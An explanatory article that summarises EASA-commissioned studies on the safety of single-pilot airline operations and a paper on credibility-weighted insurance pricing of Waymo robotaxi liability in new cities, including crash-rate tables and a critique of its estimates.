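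EASA commissioned a study of whether flying with one pilot at the controls could be as safe as flying with two. Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, combined earlier research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. They compared one-pilot and two-pilot crews in situations such as bad weather, fire and loss of cabin pressure.

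*Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) describes a test of five crews in an Airbus A320 simulator. The pilots arrived at 3 a.m., and each captain later flew alone while the first officer slept in the cockpit. For two crews, the rest period lasted the full two and a half hours, and an engine caught fire 40 minutes after it ended. For the other three, the destination airport closed after 67 minutes, so the captain had to wake the first officer, and an engine caught fire three minutes later.

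The newly woken crews dealt with the fire about as quickly as the others. But one of the three first officers felt unfit to act, so the captain completed the checks alone. Four of the five crews reported high fatigue during the rest period, and several captains thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Fischer and colleagues had planned to test ten crews twice each but struggled to recruit them, so the similar response times are weak evidence that waking up causes no problem.

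In *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) used an Airbus A350 simulator to test how lone pilots handled a sick passenger and a double hydraulic failure. The resting pilots stayed awake in a briefing room or at the coffee bar. After the alarm, they had to stay out of all decisions for 15 minutes to represent the time needed to wake fully. Most participants found that rule hard to follow. One lone pilot chose an unsuitable diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned.

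Zon and Roelen identified several problems that existing cockpits do not solve:

- **Incapacity.** In an older experiment, a second pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. No available monitoring system can detect the same range of problems as reliably.
- **Waking up.** Grogginess can last up to 35 minutes. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, the resting pilot may have only 15 seconds to wake and put on an oxygen mask.
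- **Cross-checking.** Nobody is there to notice the lone pilot's mistakes, and software can check only some tasks.
- **Toilet breaks.** Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between breaks on average, less than the planned rest period.

The researchers concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". This doesn't prove that flying with one pilot would be unsafe, because the manufacturers had not given the researchers details of their planned systems, which might solve some of the problems. But a company that wants to remove a safeguard should have to show that its replacement works, and nobody has done so.

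The saving is uncertain too. Zon and Roelen expected no economic benefit unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours, while the new equipment, procedures and training would cost money. EASA now plans to develop better cockpit technology for ordinary two-pilot flights first. Airlines could then measure how well it detects a sleeping or sick pilot while a second pilot is still in the cockpit.

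### Pricing a new city

When a person causes a crash while driving, their insurer usually pays. A robotaxi has no driver, so the operator, the manufacturer or their insurers are likely to pay instead. In Britain, a 2018 law makes the vehicle's insurer pay the victim first and lets it recover the money from whoever was responsible. Insurers have to set a premium before the cars have any record in a new city.

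Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, starts from a standard insurance formula:

estimate = Z × the city's own rate + (1 − Z) × the average rate

Z, the credibility weight, runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the amount of local experience. Jang applied the formula to 648 Waymo crashes between June 2025 and April 2026:

| City | Crashes per million miles | Z | Estimate |
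|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Phoenix | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| Los Angeles | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

Austin has the highest rate but the least mileage, so its estimate moves most of the way to the average of 5.59. Its own rate is also doubtful because Jang divided Waymo's recent mileage between cities by their shares of total mileage since the service began. This probably gives a newer market like Austin too few miles.

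A service has no crash rate in a city it hasn't entered, so Jang estimates one from cities with similar roads, population and crash history. Boston most resembles San Francisco, and Denver resembles Austin and Phoenix. The model predicts 1.18 crashes per million miles for Boston, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 8.3, and 0.98 for Denver.

These central estimates look far too low. Boston's is about a sixth of San Francisco's actual rate, and both estimates are below the actual rate in every city where Waymo has a record. This is probably because Jang's formula for new cities leaves out the effect of the software version. For the version involved in about 99% of the crashes, that effect multiplies the rate by roughly six. Including it would raise Boston's estimate to about 7, close to San Francisco's rate. Insurers should not use the published figures until this is resolved.

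The borrowing method has not been shown to improve predictions either. When Jang predicted each city's crashes from the other three, the predictions that used similarity were no better than those that treated all cities alike. Jang's simulations suggest that it would take about 12 cities to show a benefit reliably. Software updates also make even a long local record less useful.

Most of these crashes do not lead to a claim against Waymo. Swiss Re's study found about 0.43 liability claims per million miles, less than a tenth of the crash rate. If the average claim were $50,000, covering them would cost the insurer about 2 cents per mile. Even if a new city were ten times as risky, the cost would be about 22 cents per mile, which an operator charging $3 per mile could afford. Ordinary premiums are therefore unlikely to stop a company from expanding too soon. An insurer has more influence if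 it refuses to cover driving on freeways or in snow until the company has evidence from those conditions, or if it makes the company pay the first several million dollars of any claim.
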